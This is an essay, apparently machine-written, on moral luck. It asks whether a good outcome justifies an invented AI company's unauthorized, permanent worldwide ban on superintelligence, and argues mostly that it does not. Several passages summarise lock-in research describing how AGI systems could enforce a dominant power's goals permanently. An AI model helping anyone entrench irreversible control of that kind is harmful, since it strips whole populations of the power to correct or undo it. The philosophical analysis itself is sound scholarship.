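# Moral luck and unauthorized irreversible gambles: does a good outcome justify them?

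## The question and the case to be judged

Moral luck occurs when a correct moral judgment of a person depends on things that person did not control. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in 1976 and expected it to sound like an oxymoron, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). A long tradition, led by Immanuel Kant, holds that luck has no place in morality, but Williams and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that everyday praise and blame depend on it. Their best-known examples, a motorist and a painter (Gauguin) who leaves his family for his art, are fairly small in scale. The problem is harder when the gamble is enormous, the gambler had no authority to stake other people's lives on it, and nobody can reverse the result. If such a gamble turns out well, does that justify it?

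### The lab case

The following example is invented, numbers included.

An AI company, well ahead of its competitors, has built systems powerful enough to enforce a rule on the whole world. Its directors fear that a rival will eventually build a superintelligence (an AI that is much better than people at almost every kind of mental work) and lose control of it. So they set their own systems to permanently block every superintelligence project worldwide. No law permits this, and no government or electorate has asked for it. Nobody, including the directors, can repeal the ban.

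They could instead have negotiated a shared limit with their rivals and with governments. On the evidence at the time, a negotiated limit was more likely to hold but would have produced a slightly less good world, because every party would have wanted concessions.

| Option | Chance of a good result | Value of that result | Chance of catastrophe (value 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the ban | 70% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
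| Negotiate | 80% | 90 | 20% | 72 |

The expected value is the average result, with each outcome weighted by its chance, which gives 0.7 × 100 = 70 for the ban and 0.8 × 90 = 72 for the talks. The directors impose the ban, no catastrophe follows, and the outcome is worth 100.

The gap between 70 and 72 is deliberately narrow. The two options would have tied if the ban's chance of success had been 72%, or if the negotiated world had been worth 87.5 instead of 90. Someone who wants to defend the company therefore needs to change the estimates only slightly, and should expect other people to check those changes. The difference in danger is larger, because by imposing the ban the directors raised everyone's chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30% in return for a chance at the last ten points of value. The table also leaves out whether anyone authorized the ban. Its values measure only how well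 the world goes, so they would be the same if every parliament on Earth had voted for it.

The directors lacked a mandate, which is authority to make a decision, given by the people it binds or by a procedure those people accept. Shareholders may have given the directors authority over the company's money and staff, but they could not give them authority over everybody else, because the shareholders never had it. An unauthorized gamble is a risky choice that binds or endangers people who have not empowered the chooser to make it. The ban is also an irreversible arrangement, meaning a rule, institution or distribution of power that the people living under it cannot later undo.

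### Four verdicts in one word

Ten years on, with the world in good shape, somebody remarks that the company was justified. That could mean any of four things:

- The choice was right.
- The directors deserve credit, or at least no blame.
- The company did not wrong the people it bound and endangered.
- The world should keep the ban.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck distinguishes between judging actions as right or wrong, judging states of affairs as good or bad, and judging whether people are responsible and deserve praise or blame. Whether a particular person now has a complaint and what to do next are further questions.

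An ordinary case shows how much the four can differ. A guest at a village wedding gets very drunk, then drives the neighbours' two tired children home without asking their parents. He meets nobody on the road and the children get home safely. Driving was plainly the wrong choice. He deserves blame, but it is unclear how much he deserves compared with an equally drunk guest who runs someone over, a puzzle Nagel raised using a similar driver. The parents have a complaint against him even if they never find out. Even so, the children should stay at home rather than be driven back to the wedding to undo the wrong.

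So "he got them home safely" is an excellent reason for leaving the children in bed, but it does little or nothing to show that he should have driven. The parents' permission would not have made the drive acceptable either, because they had no standing to accept the risk for others on the road. The company is in a similar position on a much larger scale, because its gamble put everyone at risk and only the people at risk could have consented to it.

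Some political decisions would still have wronged people if they had turned out better. In the Munich agreement of 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's occupation of the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, imagines that Hitler then died of a heart attack and never overran Europe. Nagel thinks Munich would not have been the great moral disaster it became, but Chamberlain would still have "utterly betrayed the Czechs".

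The wedding differs from the lab case in one way that matters for the last verdict. Children asleep in their own beds place no burden on anyone the next morning, whereas a permanent ban goes on binding people, including people born long after the directors are dead. It still makes sense to ask whether to keep a rule that nobody can repeal, because people living under it decide whether to support it willingly and whether to spend effort looking for a way out, and what looks impossible to undo today may prove to be only very hard. The ban's success so far is one consideration in those decisions, and a judge could think the ban a good rule but its permanence a bad feature.

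### Right on which information?

Suppose a second company, in another world, has the same lead, evidence and fears. Its directors impose the same ban, but there the outcome that had a 30% chance occurs. The two boards did not differ in anything they controlled, only in resultant luck, which is luck in how one's action turns out.

The Control Principle is attractive. It holds that people are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what is being assessed depends on factors under their control. If it is right, a judge may not think better of the first board than of the second. Nagel found the principle appealing but thought it incomplete. He wrote that when someone decides under uncertainty, one kind of assessment is possible in advance, and another has to wait "because the outcome determines what has been done".

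The dispute eases somewhat once it is clear what "right" is relative to. An act has evidence-relative justification if it was the right choice on the evidence available at the time, and fact-relative justification if it was the right choice given all the facts, including how things turned out. The terms come from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who applied them to wrongness in *On What Matters*. An essay on his distinctions in The Philosophers' Magazine, *not knowing everything that matters*, gives the example of someone who takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He did the child an enormous favour given all the facts, but on the evidence he had, he was simply being nasty.

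The two senses give opposite answers in the lab case. On the evidence, the ban was worth 70 and the talks 72, so imposing the ban was narrowly the wrong choice, even setting aside the question of authority. On the facts, the ban delivered 100 and talks could have delivered at most 90, so imposing it was better than negotiating, however the talks would have gone. This result depends on these particular numbers, and it makes the company's defence about as strong as a defence from results can be.

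How much better the ban did than the talks depends on how the talks would have ended. The ban gained the world ten points if they would have succeeded, and a hundred if they would have collapsed into catastrophe. Nobody ever observes this counterfactual outcome, the result of the option not taken. The American Revolution has one too. Nagel remarks in a parenthesis that peaceful efforts at reform might eventually have succeeded.

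Parfit also has a belief-relative sense, which concerns what would have been right if the decider's beliefs had been true. Suppose the directors were sincerely 95% sure their ban would work. They would have been comparing 95% with 72%, and holding back would have seemed close to negligent to them. Their certainty may affect how harshly we should judge them, but it does not change what the evidence supported. Powerful people who like their plan are not the most reliable judges of how likely it is to work.

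The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine considers replacing these several kinds of wrongness with a single sense of "wrong" plus a qualifier, such as "wrong given only her evidence" or "wrong given only her beliefs". It concludes that the qualifier makes no sense, because no act is right or wrong given only a few facts and nothing about the rest of the world. Even whether a promise binds depends on whether someone extracted it by threats. The essay finds every option unsatisfactory, including Parfit's. This disagreement over vocabulary matters less than it might for judging the company. There are at least two questions to ask about its choice, and they have different answers here, so anyone who calls the choice "justified" should indicate which question they are answering.

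### Why permanence is conceivable

For most of history nobody needed a theory of irreversible worldwide arrangements, because nobody could create such an arrangement. Regimes meant to last for ever ended for ordinary reasons such as invasion, rebellion or the death of the leader, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove those causes. They argue that digital storage with error correction and copies in many places could preserve a detailed statement of goals without loss. AI systems that reliably pursue those goals could then do the work that rulers now have to entrust to people, who have wishes of their own and sometimes change sides. An institution with unchallenged military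 and economic dominance could, in their view, use such systems to watch for threats and stop them early. One goal they suggest an institution might preserve this way is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is similar to the ban in the lab case.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes what a dominant power would do. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, make sure that the military and police machines obey that constitution, and store copies of the AGI in several locations. It would periodically reload the original copy to check that the working copies have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution. The arrangement does not have to be permanent at first, because rulers who can secure ten years may use them to secure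 twenty, and then forty.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a single company. Finnveden and colleagues argue for what is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals over time than that the goals could be stored. The bigger problem for the lab case is that they get stability over millions of years by assuming that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution, and the company has no such agreement.

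Other writers fill part of that gap. MacAskill allows that the dominant power might be a company. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a firm or country with a temporary technological lead could grab unclaimed resources in the solar system and outgrow everyone else without fighting them. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) argues that people with a near-monopoly on AGI that does what they want could take control of humanity if they chose. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that advanced AI could let people or countries make irrevocable commitments without anyone else's agreement.

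*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) cautions that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The lab case is permanent by stipulation, but someone judging a real arrangement would have to ask whether it could be undone, because a ban that a determined coalition could repeal in thirty years is a much smaller imposition than one that nobody can ever repeal.

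It is also hard to say what counts as irreversible. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord writes of key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in as a long-run feature of the world going from notably uncertain to much less uncertain, partly because it is hard to say who is "able" to change something when the beings concerned were built not to want to. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's best guess for ever from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to changing its mind. That difference is most of what matters in judging an unauthorized gamble, so the lab case should be judged by whether the people living under the ban can undo it.

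### The order of the work

The judge must first decide whether a good outcome can ever justify a choice, and whether it can change what the person who made it deserves. A judge who answers no to both questions may disregard the good outcome when judging the directors, but will still have to take it into account when deciding about the ban.

Next, the judge reconstructs the odds as they stood before the decision, preferably from what people wrote at the time. The judge separately checks who, if anyone, had given the directors authority to run a risk of that size, because good odds would not show that they had it. Only then does the judge estimate what negotiating would have brought, since this is guesswork and should rest on whatever the documents can settle. The judge then reviews everything for mistakes caused by knowing the outcome. Finally, the judge decides what to do about the directors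 and what to do about the ban, and the two decisions may well go different ways.

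## Whether success can justify the choice

Williams gave the best-known argument that success can justify a choice that nothing could have justified beforehand. He called this retrospective justification because it becomes available only when people know the result. The full text of his essay, *Moral Luck*, is on the website Information Philosopher. It contains the best philosophical material for defending the directors, but also a short passage about trustees that considerably weakens that defense.

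Williams argued against an idea he traced to Kant, that moral worth is the only kind of value luck cannot affect. Luck helps determine who is rich or healthy, but on Kant's view anyone can be good, because goodness depends on what people intend, not on what they bring about. Williams saw the appeal of this idea, since it makes up a little for the unfairness of luck elsewhere. But it does so only if moral worth is also the most important kind of value. He wanted to know whether luck can determine if someone was justified even at that most important level.

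Most of Williams's essay is about how people look back on their own decisions and make sense of them. He hardly discusses morality itself until the last pages, which is one reason readers still disagree about what he showed. In his later postscript, he accepted that his wording may have encouraged misunderstandings. *Ethical Diachronicity, Metaethical (Non-)Factualism* quotes him as saying there that he had raised "three different issues at once", the third being retrospective justification.

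### A painter who might not be any good

Williams used Gauguin as an example without tying himself to the facts of Gauguin's life. He chose to discuss a Gauguin who feels his family's claims on him, rather than one who simply does not care about them. This Gauguin knows that things will be grim for his family if he leaves, but goes to Tahiti anyway because he believes he can really be a painter there. Nobody can foresee whether he will succeed. A concert pianist with a broken wrist can expect to play again once it heals, but Gauguin is betting on a talent he has not yet clearly shown.

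In such a situation, Williams claimed, "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". On his view, if Gauguin fails, he did the wrong thing, both in the obvious sense that it came out badly and in the sense that he has no basis for thinking he was justified in leaving. If he succeeds, he does have that basis. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, reads this as a guarded claim, since having a basis for thinking oneself justified is less than being justified.

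Williams doubted that a moral rule could have told Gauguin in advance that he was allowed to leave his family. A rule that lets great artists neglect their families is useless to a man who does not know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams asked, "Should Gauguin consult professors of art?" He thought a rule for people who are reasonably convinced was no better, because nobody can say what reasonable conviction would be in such a case.

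Some of this carries over to the lab case. Directors cannot apply a rule that lets a company impose a ban if the ban will work, because they have no way of knowing whether it will. A rule that lets them act when they are convinced would favour overconfident boards, such as one that is 95% sure of a plan with a 70% chance of working. But requiring reasonable conviction makes much more sense for a safety method than for artistic genius, because outside engineers can test the method and find holes that its inventors missed. The directors also had odds to work with, and even a crude rule such as "take the option with the better expected value" would have led them to negotiate. Williams's argument applies only to choices that nobody could have sensibly judged in advance, and the lab case, with its neat table of odds, is not one of them. A real decision might come closer, because any figure for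 the chance of something that has never happened before is partly a guess.

Williams did not think that adding up benefits would help either. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce, can say afterwards that it is better that Gauguin went. Williams took this to mean roughly that it is better that it happened, which leaves open whether Gauguin's decision was justified. He also remarked that on standard versions of utilitarianism the decision apparently gets better as the paintings become more popular. His more serious complaint was that adding up benefits takes account only of whether good paintings resulted, when he thought that the reason for a failure also mattered a great deal.

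### Being wrong and being stopped

Suppose Gauguin injures himself on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. His family has lost him for nothing, but he will never find out whether he was wrong. If he instead arrives safely, paints for years and turns out to be mediocre, he learns that he was wrong.

The injury is a matter of extrinsic luck, or luck in outside events that help or stop a project. Gauguin's talent is a matter of intrinsic luck, or luck in whether the project itself was sound. He needs good luck of both kinds to succeed, and so to be justified, but only an intrinsic failure can show that he was unjustified. The injured Gauguin therefore has no justification for leaving, but nothing proves that leaving was a mistake.

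Williams counted Gauguin's talent as luck relative to the evidence Gauguin had when he decided, because as far as he could tell then, he might not have had it. If Gauguin succeeded, someone might say afterwards that he had known all along. Williams replied that such knowledge would have been no use to him at the time, because he could not have told it apart from confidence.

In most projects, intrinsic luck does not depend on one person alone. Williams's example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and her son for her lover, Vronsky. She knows that this hurts other people, above all her son, and Williams supposes that she could have lived with that knowledge if things had gone better. They go badly because the couple's social situation and her own state of mind make them need more from the relationship than it can give. This is an intrinsic failure, but Vronsky is part of the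 cause. His suicide would also have been an intrinsic failure, while his death in an accident would have been an extrinsic misfortune. Williams thinks that Anna finds what she did insupportable at the end because only the life she hoped for could have justified it, and events had "not just negated, but refuted" her hopes.

The ban is much more like Anna's project than Gauguin's. Whether it was a sound idea depends on both the company's engineering and how billions of people respond to living under a rule they cannot change.

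### Regret, and why success gets in its way

Williams used regret to work out where someone like Gauguin stands when he looks back. Ordinary regret is the thought that things would have been better otherwise, and anyone can feel it about anything. Agent-regret is regret people feel about their own actions, including what those actions caused by accident. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab will be horrified, but the driver will feel something different, and he may want to make amends in a way that would be strange coming from the passenger. His friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too readily.

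Gauguin chose to go, so his case differs from an accident. He will regret going only if he fails.

To explain why, Williams compared this with ordinary decisions. Someone who thinks carefully and gets a bad result can regret the result but stand by how he decided. Someone who decides carelessly and gets a good result can be glad of it but still alarmed at himself. In both cases, judging how he deliberated is useful because he will face similar decisions and can resolve to think the same way or better next time. Gauguin will not face his choice repeatedly. He identifies with the project and not with a method of choosing, so if he succeeds, he will look back on the decision from a life that gets much of its meaning from having gone to Tahiti. Williams argued that he cannot both welcome that life and, at a more basic level, regret the decision that led to it. If he fails and finds nothing else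 to live for, the decision will be what he regrets most.

The American philosopher John Rawls advised people to choose so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. Williams objected that the later self who does the blaming is partly a product of the earlier choice, so nobody can consult that self in advance as a neutral judge. For the same reason, people who gambled and won are somewhat unreliable judges of their own gambles. A director looking back on the ban after ten years, for example, will be judging it from a life it has shaped.

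The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck disputes the link between regret and justification. It draws on the philosopher Brian Rosebury, who pointed out that a driver can almost never be sure he did everything possible, since he might have driven a little more slowly or had his brakes checked sooner. His special regret is therefore rational even on the ordinary view, on which justification depends on what a person knew at the time, so it gives us no reason to think that results can justify anything afterwards.

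### What success does not buy

Williams held that success may give Gauguin something to say in his defense, but the people he left do not have to accept it and may still blame him with good reason. If he fails, he will have no defense to offer.

Nagel took the family's lasting grievance as one sign that Gauguin's feelings about his success need not be moral feelings. Williams replied that this assumes nobody can justifiably complain about a morally justified act, and he thought politics shows otherwise. We can approve of what a politician achieved, and of the choice that achieved it, while knowing that he cheated or injured particular people along the way. Williams said we should not expect those people to approve, or patronise them by supposing that they are too closely involved to see that their complaints are unjustified. In his view, their complaints are justified, and they are entitled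 to refuse an explanation that the rest of us accept.

In the lab case, it is hard to find anyone who counts as "the rest of us." Williams's politician wrongs some people while others look on, but the directors raised the risk of catastrophe for everyone alive. Each person can forgive the directors only for the risk to himself or herself, so even a large majority could not forgive them on behalf of the others. People born later are closer to being onlookers, and Williams did say that distance in time changes how we judge. But the ban binds them too, so they have a complaint of their own even if they never faced the original danger.

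### The trustee

The passage that counts against the directors comes from Williams's discussion of decisions that affect only the person who makes them. To show how things differ when other people have a grievance, he mentions a trustee who looks after money for infants. The trustee might put the money at risk through error or oversight, or by choosing a high-risk strategy that he would be entitled to choose with his own money. Williams wrote that the trustee may not gamble like this even if the children are sure to receive whatever he wins, and that a good result "will not remove, or start to remove" the objection.

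This is a much stronger statement than anything Williams says against Gauguin. It means that winning does not answer the complaint even in part, because the complaint was that the money was not the gambler's to bet, and that was just as true after he won.

The trustee looks like a closer model than Gauguin for somebody who decides for everyone. Gauguin's choice harms his family, but he gambles mainly his own life and does not claim to do so for their benefit. The directors, like a trustee, risked other people's futures and meant those people to benefit from success. Gauguin's justification also depends on success giving his life a meaning it would otherwise lack. It would be bizarre for a trustee to tell the infants' lawyer that the investment had given his life a meaning, and almost as bizarre for the directors to say this to the world.

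The directors are in a worse position than the trustee in one respect, because somebody did appoint the trustee. They are in a better position in another, because a trustee can normally leave the money somewhere safe, whereas even the talks carried a 20% chance of catastrophe. With the directors' odds, a trustee would be choosing between a bank with an 80% chance of paying the infants 90 and a scheme with a 70% chance of paying them 100, with everything lost otherwise. Moving the money into the scheme would still be a gamble for a slightly bigger prize. If the scheme were the safer of the two, choosing it would be ordinary prudence, and the complaint that he gambled would have little force. He would then have to answer only whether anybody had put him in charge. The comparison therefore depends on the odds as well as on whose money it is, and a judge who finds that the company took the safer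 option should rely less on the comparison.

Williams can also reasonably be read the other way. He says that the objection to the trustee survives success, but not that nothing speaks in the trustee's favour. His remarks on politicians show that he thinks an act can be justified even when someone has a justified complaint about it. He also contrasts Gauguin with Anna, whose happiness would have been good mainly for her and Vronsky, whereas Gauguin's success "can yield a good for the world". Spectators therefore have reason to be glad that he succeeded, and hence that he tried. A ban that saves the world from catastrophe does more good than any number of paintings, and it benefits nearly everyone. On this reading, the directors wronged people but were justified, and the rest of the world should be glad that they were bold.

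The weak point in this reading is the step from being glad of the result to being glad of the attempt. According to Williams, what we approve of in a politician depends partly on what system of government we want and what kind of people we want working in it. Someone pleased with this ban can still think it bad to live in a world where company boards impose permanent rules with a 70% chance of success when talks would have had an 80% chance. Gauguin was not in charge of anything, so we don't have to ask what would happen if people like him were. Even in his case, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that our gratitude for the paintings may be no guide to whether it was better that he left.

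### Why did the ban work?

Even if the rest of Williams's argument fails, the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic luck is useful to someone judging a choice, because it leads them to ask why things went well.

Suppose the 70% and 30% in the lab case arose as follows. There was a 50% chance that the company's method for controlling its enforcement systems was sound. If the method was unsound, there was a 60% chance that something, perhaps a rival's attempt to get round the ban, would expose the flaw and the systems would run out of control. The chance of catastrophe was therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The remaining 70% consists of the 50% chance that the method was sound and a 20% chance that it was unsound but nothing exposed the flaw.

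The good result raises the chance that the method was sound from 50% to 50 out of 70, or about 71%. That leaves a 29% chance that the method was unsound and the world avoided disaster because nobody tested the method hard enough to make it fail.

On Williams's account these two explanations should lead to different verdicts. If the method was sound, the project succeeded on its own merits, as it would for a Gauguin who really could paint. If the danger never came, the success was good extrinsic luck. Williams does not discuss success of that kind, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, with the example of an eccentric critic who finds a way to make Gauguin's mediocre pictures meaningful to people. It suggests that Gauguin would then be neither justified nor unjustified, just as if an injury had stopped him. The directors would be in the same position if nobody ever learned whether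 their method was sound.

Suppose, though, that engineers later examine the systems and find that a serious attack would have turned them against everyone. Nobody has been hurt, but the directors' belief that they had a safe way to enforce the ban was false. For Williams, an intrinsic failure reveals the project as empty, and this discovery seems to do that even though the result was good. The case also differs from Gauguin's because his finished paintings have already shown his talent, while a permanent ban needs its method to keep working, and the flaw could still make it fail.

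The danger might also have been missing because nobody could have built a superintelligence anyway. In that case the ban prevented nothing, and the directors bound the whole world for no benefit, even if their machines ran smoothly.

A judge should therefore treat ten years without attacks differently from ten years of defeated attacks, even if the world is equally well off after both. The judge should also watch how the defence describes the project. Almost any good luck can look like part of a plan to "keep the world safe", but far less of it can look like part of a plan to "keep the world safe by this method".

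Heuer (2022), in *Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams*, argues that a success resulting from conditions internal to a project is not a lucky success, and that the luck which defeats responsibility is always external. On this view, directors whose method was sound could claim the success as their own work and not as a fluke, though it would be harder to claim full credit if they had put the method's chances at 50%. The argument does not help with the trustee's problem, because an excellent investor who bets the infants' money on shares he has analysed brilliantly still has no right to bet it.

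### Trivial or incoherent

Zeb Dempsey's short essay *On Moral Luck* defends Williams against objections, including a dilemma that Dempsey credits to Heuer. If Williams meant fact-relative justification, which takes into account everything that happened, he was right that it depends on luck, but this is hardly worth saying, since everybody knows that the best bet on the evidence can lose. If he meant evidence-relative justification, his claim is incoherent, because the reasons Gauguin had when he left cannot depend on what happened years later.

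Much of the company's defence in the lab case depends on confusing the better choice given the facts with the better choice given the evidence. The ban was the better choice given the facts, but only in the sense that buying a winning lottery ticket always is. It was the worse choice given the evidence, and no later event can change what the evidence was. Someone who says that the directors "proved to be justified" is using the certainty of the first judgment to settle the second. To avoid this mistake, the directors' defender needs another sense of "justified".

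Dempsey gives the example of someone who justifies a terrible chess move, in a sense, by pointing out that the rules allow it. The rule is no reason to make the move, so some justifications do not depend on reasons for acting, and perhaps Williams had one of those in mind. The example shows that the dilemma leaves something out. But the chess player is claiming permission under rules that both players accept, and the directors cannot do the same, because no rule allowed the ban.

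Dempsey's other example is more helpful to them. A politician in a corrupt state can win office only by handing contracts to builders with mafia backing, and intends to clean up the government afterwards. If the politician succeeds, he or she has a good answer for angry citizens, that the corruption was necessary to end corruption. A politician who becomes as corrupt as everyone else can't give that answer, and good intentions do not replace it. Dempsey concludes that how well people can answer objections may depend on how things turn out, and finds it hard to see how this could be irrelevant to justification.

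This seems right, and it distinguishes directors who kept the world safe from directors who used their machines to make themselves rich. But the politician's answer depends on the claim that the act was necessary. The directors could have negotiated, with a better chance of success, so they cannot say that imposing the ban was the only way. The most they can say is that they had a reason, that they kept their word and that the ban worked. All of that is worth something, but the citizens can reply that negotiation was more likely to work and would have included them.

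### What Gauguin's justification consists of

If success gives Gauguin something other than good reasons or a good result, we should be able to say what it is. Lang looks for an answer in Williams's text and considers six readings, several of which fix a problem in the one before.

The simplest explanation is that the value of the paintings justifies Gauguin. But then it should make no difference whether an injury or a lack of talent prevented him from painting them, and Williams says that it makes a great difference. Anna's case also has nothing comparable to the paintings. Perhaps, then, Gauguin is justified because he fulfils himself. That explanation could apply to Anna too, but it would also justify a man who is perfectly content to paint badly. He would not have to wait and see how things turned out, so luck would hardly matter.

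Lang then considers whether regret can explain how success justifies the choice. In one version, Gauguin is justified because he knows in advance that success would free him of regret. Lang points out that he cannot know this, and that if he were sure of it, we might suspect that he had already stopped feeling responsible for his family. In another version, success itself removes the regret. But the lorry driver, who did nothing wrong, cannot escape agent-regret, so it is unclear why Gauguin, whom his family can rightly blame, should escape it. Besides, a person can lack regret for something because he has stopped caring about it.

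On the reading that Lang thinks comes closest to Williams, success changes Gauguin's perspective so that both the painting and the leaving look right to him, though he can still remember his earlier view and feel some of its force. This fits most of the text, but Lang still finds it inadequate. He imagines a Gauguin who achieves very little as a painter, regrets it, and then comes to feel that the journey was worthwhile. This man's perspective has changed too, but it is hard to believe that he has found a justification. Perspectives can get worse as well as better, and Williams does not say how to tell which changes count. A Kantian can reply that Gauguin has only left morality, not escaped it.

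That last worry is more serious for the directors than for a painter. People who took control of something enormous and have held it for ten comfortable years will very likely be less troubled by having taken it than they were at first, whether or not they were right. Their peace of mind is therefore no evidence either way. For the new outlook to count in their favour, somebody would have to show that it is better, using reasons that also make sense to people who never held the power.

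Dan-Cohen (2008), in *Luck and Identity*, explains the missing regret differently. He suggests that some decisions start a project that comes to define who a person is. If painting is part of what makes Gauguin who he is, then wishing he had stayed in France as a bank teller means wishing he were somebody else, which makes no sense. This would explain why a successful Gauguin cannot coherently regret leaving, while a failed one can, since not being a painter usually doesn't define a person.

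Dan-Cohen then turns this against Williams. He imagines a lifelong swindler who realises in old age how nasty and wasteful his life has been. Swindling made him who he is, so he can no more wish it away than Gauguin can wish away his painting. Yet nobody would say that this justifies the swindling even slightly. A person can be unable to regret something without approving of it, and a successful Gauguin can still recognise that he imposed unjustified burdens on other people. Lang reports a similar argument from the philosopher Jay Wallace about a girl who has a child at fourteen. She could have foreseen that she would love the child and be unable to regret having had it, but that does not show that her decision was right at the time.

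This matters in the lab case because the people who cannot regret the ban may include its victims. A woman born thirty years after the directors acted has parents who met in the world the ban produced, and she has built her whole life there, so she may be unable to wish that the ban had never happened. A defender of the company could point to millions of people like her as evidence that people are content with the ban. Dan-Cohen's swindler shows why a judge should not be persuaded, because her attachment to her own life is very little evidence that anyone had the right to impose the ban on her.

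Salow's *Partiality and Retrospective Justification* gives the most careful defense of Williams, though it gives up the claim that success makes the act right. Salow distinguishes looking back with new information from looking back with new values. Suppose one Gauguin bets the family's savings on a single number at roulette and wins. He is glad he did it only because he now knows where the ball landed, and he still feels sick at the risk he took. Another Gauguin discovers in Tahiti that he has great talent and that art matters enormously to him, but then an illness stops him from painting. He wishes he had stayed at home, but because his values have changed, he can still think that what he was trying to do was worth the sacrifice. Salow argues that looking back with new values but only the old information can make remorse inappropriate, and perhaps blame too, even though the act was and remains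 wrong, whereas looking back with new information does not.

The directors mostly resemble the man at the roulette table. They are glad because they know how things turned out, and that does not bear on whether they chose well. They might also claim that their values have changed because they have come to love the world they made. If they put its worth at 103 instead of 100, the ban's expected value becomes 0.7 × 103 = 72.1 and just beats the talks, with the odds unchanged. Ten years of admiring their own work could easily produce a shift that small. Salow guards against this by counting only values that have a genuine claim on the person, such as a parent's love for an adopted child, and not whatever the person happens to feel. He thinks that other people's well-being and rights mostly have the same claim on everybody. Someone choosing for the whole world should not add a bonus for the version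 he is fond of, just as a trustee may not count his fondness for a company's shares as part of the infants' return.

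## Whether success changes the credit or blame due to the decider

Imposing the ban was a mistake given the evidence, but people often make mistakes without deserving much blame. The directors' defenders may therefore stop arguing that the choice was right and say instead that its success has earned the directors forgiveness or even credit. Nagel's essay, written as a reply to Williams, is mostly about this question of what people deserve.

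### What people control

Nagel started from the Control Principle, which holds that people are answerable only for what depends on factors they control. Ordinary reactions support it. If a woman steps on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her once you find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the corollary that two people should not be morally assessed differently if they differ only in things beyond their control. The successful directors and the failed directors in the other world differ only in that way, so by the corollary they deserve the same credit or blame.

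The problem Nagel raised was that luck affects almost everything people judge each other for. Resultant luck, which distinguishes the two boards, is only the most obvious kind. Nagel thought that someone who carries a stranger out of a burning building has done something very different from someone who drops him from the twelfth floor while trying to, even though which of these happens may depend on how slippery the ledge is.

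We could avoid this by judging only what people decide, but their decisions depend on circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations they face. Nagel imagined a man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. The directors had to decide about the ban only because their company was ahead. The directors of a slower company might have imposed the same ban, but they never had the chance and nobody blames them.

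We could then judge people by their characters, but that brings in constitutive luck, or luck in what kind of person someone is. Nagel's example is an envious man who congratulates his rivals warmly and never harms them. People still condemn him for his envy. In the lab case, a board of naturally confident people will find a 70% gamble more attractive than a board of worriers will. Finally, there is causal luck, or luck in the earlier events that determine what a person wills, which is the problem of free will. Once we subtract all this luck, the area left for judgment shrinks, in Nagel's phrase, to "an extensionless point".

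Nagel thought we could not simply drop the Control Principle as a plausible idea with too many counterexamples, because it still seems right when we apply it to new cases. Noticing that a driver did not control whether a child ran into the road is enough to make us doubt that he is worse than a driver who met nobody. Nagel admitted that he had no solution to this problem, which he compared to scepticism about knowledge, where our ordinary ways of challenging a belief, applied consistently, seem to leave us knowing nothing.

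A judge should be careful with the principle that people are not to blame for what they do not control. Someone who uses it to excuse the failed directors, because they did not control how the gamble turned out, needs to explain why it does not also excuse their choice to gamble, since they did not control the company's lead or their own temperaments either.

### Gamblers in politics

Nagel thought that resultant luck mattered especially in decisions under uncertainty. In his view, people who make such decisions stake their moral position on the result, so even those who decide carefully can be open to reproach if things go badly.

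One of Nagel's examples is the Decembrists, Russian officers who persuaded their troops to revolt against the Tsar in 1825. If they had overthrown him and established a constitutional government, they would be heroes. They failed, and Nagel held them partly responsible for the terrible punishments inflicted on the soldiers who followed them.

Nagel also imagined the American Revolution ending in bloody failure and harsher repression. Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots. In another of his examples, Hitler dies soon after the Munich agreement. The disaster would then have been much smaller, but Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs.

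The most helpful example for the directors is a person who launches a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime. He knows that he will be responsible for much pointless suffering if he fails, but that he "will be justified by the outcome" if he succeeds. The directors' defenders can say that the ban was like such a revolution and that it succeeded.

The directors need the example of revolution because more ordinary examples, such as negligence, help them much less. Nagel suggested that a negligent person's culpability is roughly their fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. This can't be exact, because a reckless driver who hits nobody would then deserve no blame, and Nagel thought he deserved some. But even on this formula, luck can only reduce a reckless driver's blame, and nobody praises him for missing the pedestrians. Nagel noticed that the outcome of a revolution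 can change the whole verdict from negative to positive.

### Too bad or too risky

Nagel wrote that some acts are so bad or so risky "that no results can make them all right".

He did not say how risky is too risky. The ban carried a 30% chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to think of a private decision that came close. The drunk wedding guest exposed two children and perhaps a few pedestrians to a far smaller risk, and nobody thinks getting home safely made his drive all right. But negotiating carried a 20% chance of catastrophe. If 30% is too risky in itself, 20% probably is too, and then the directors had no acceptable option.

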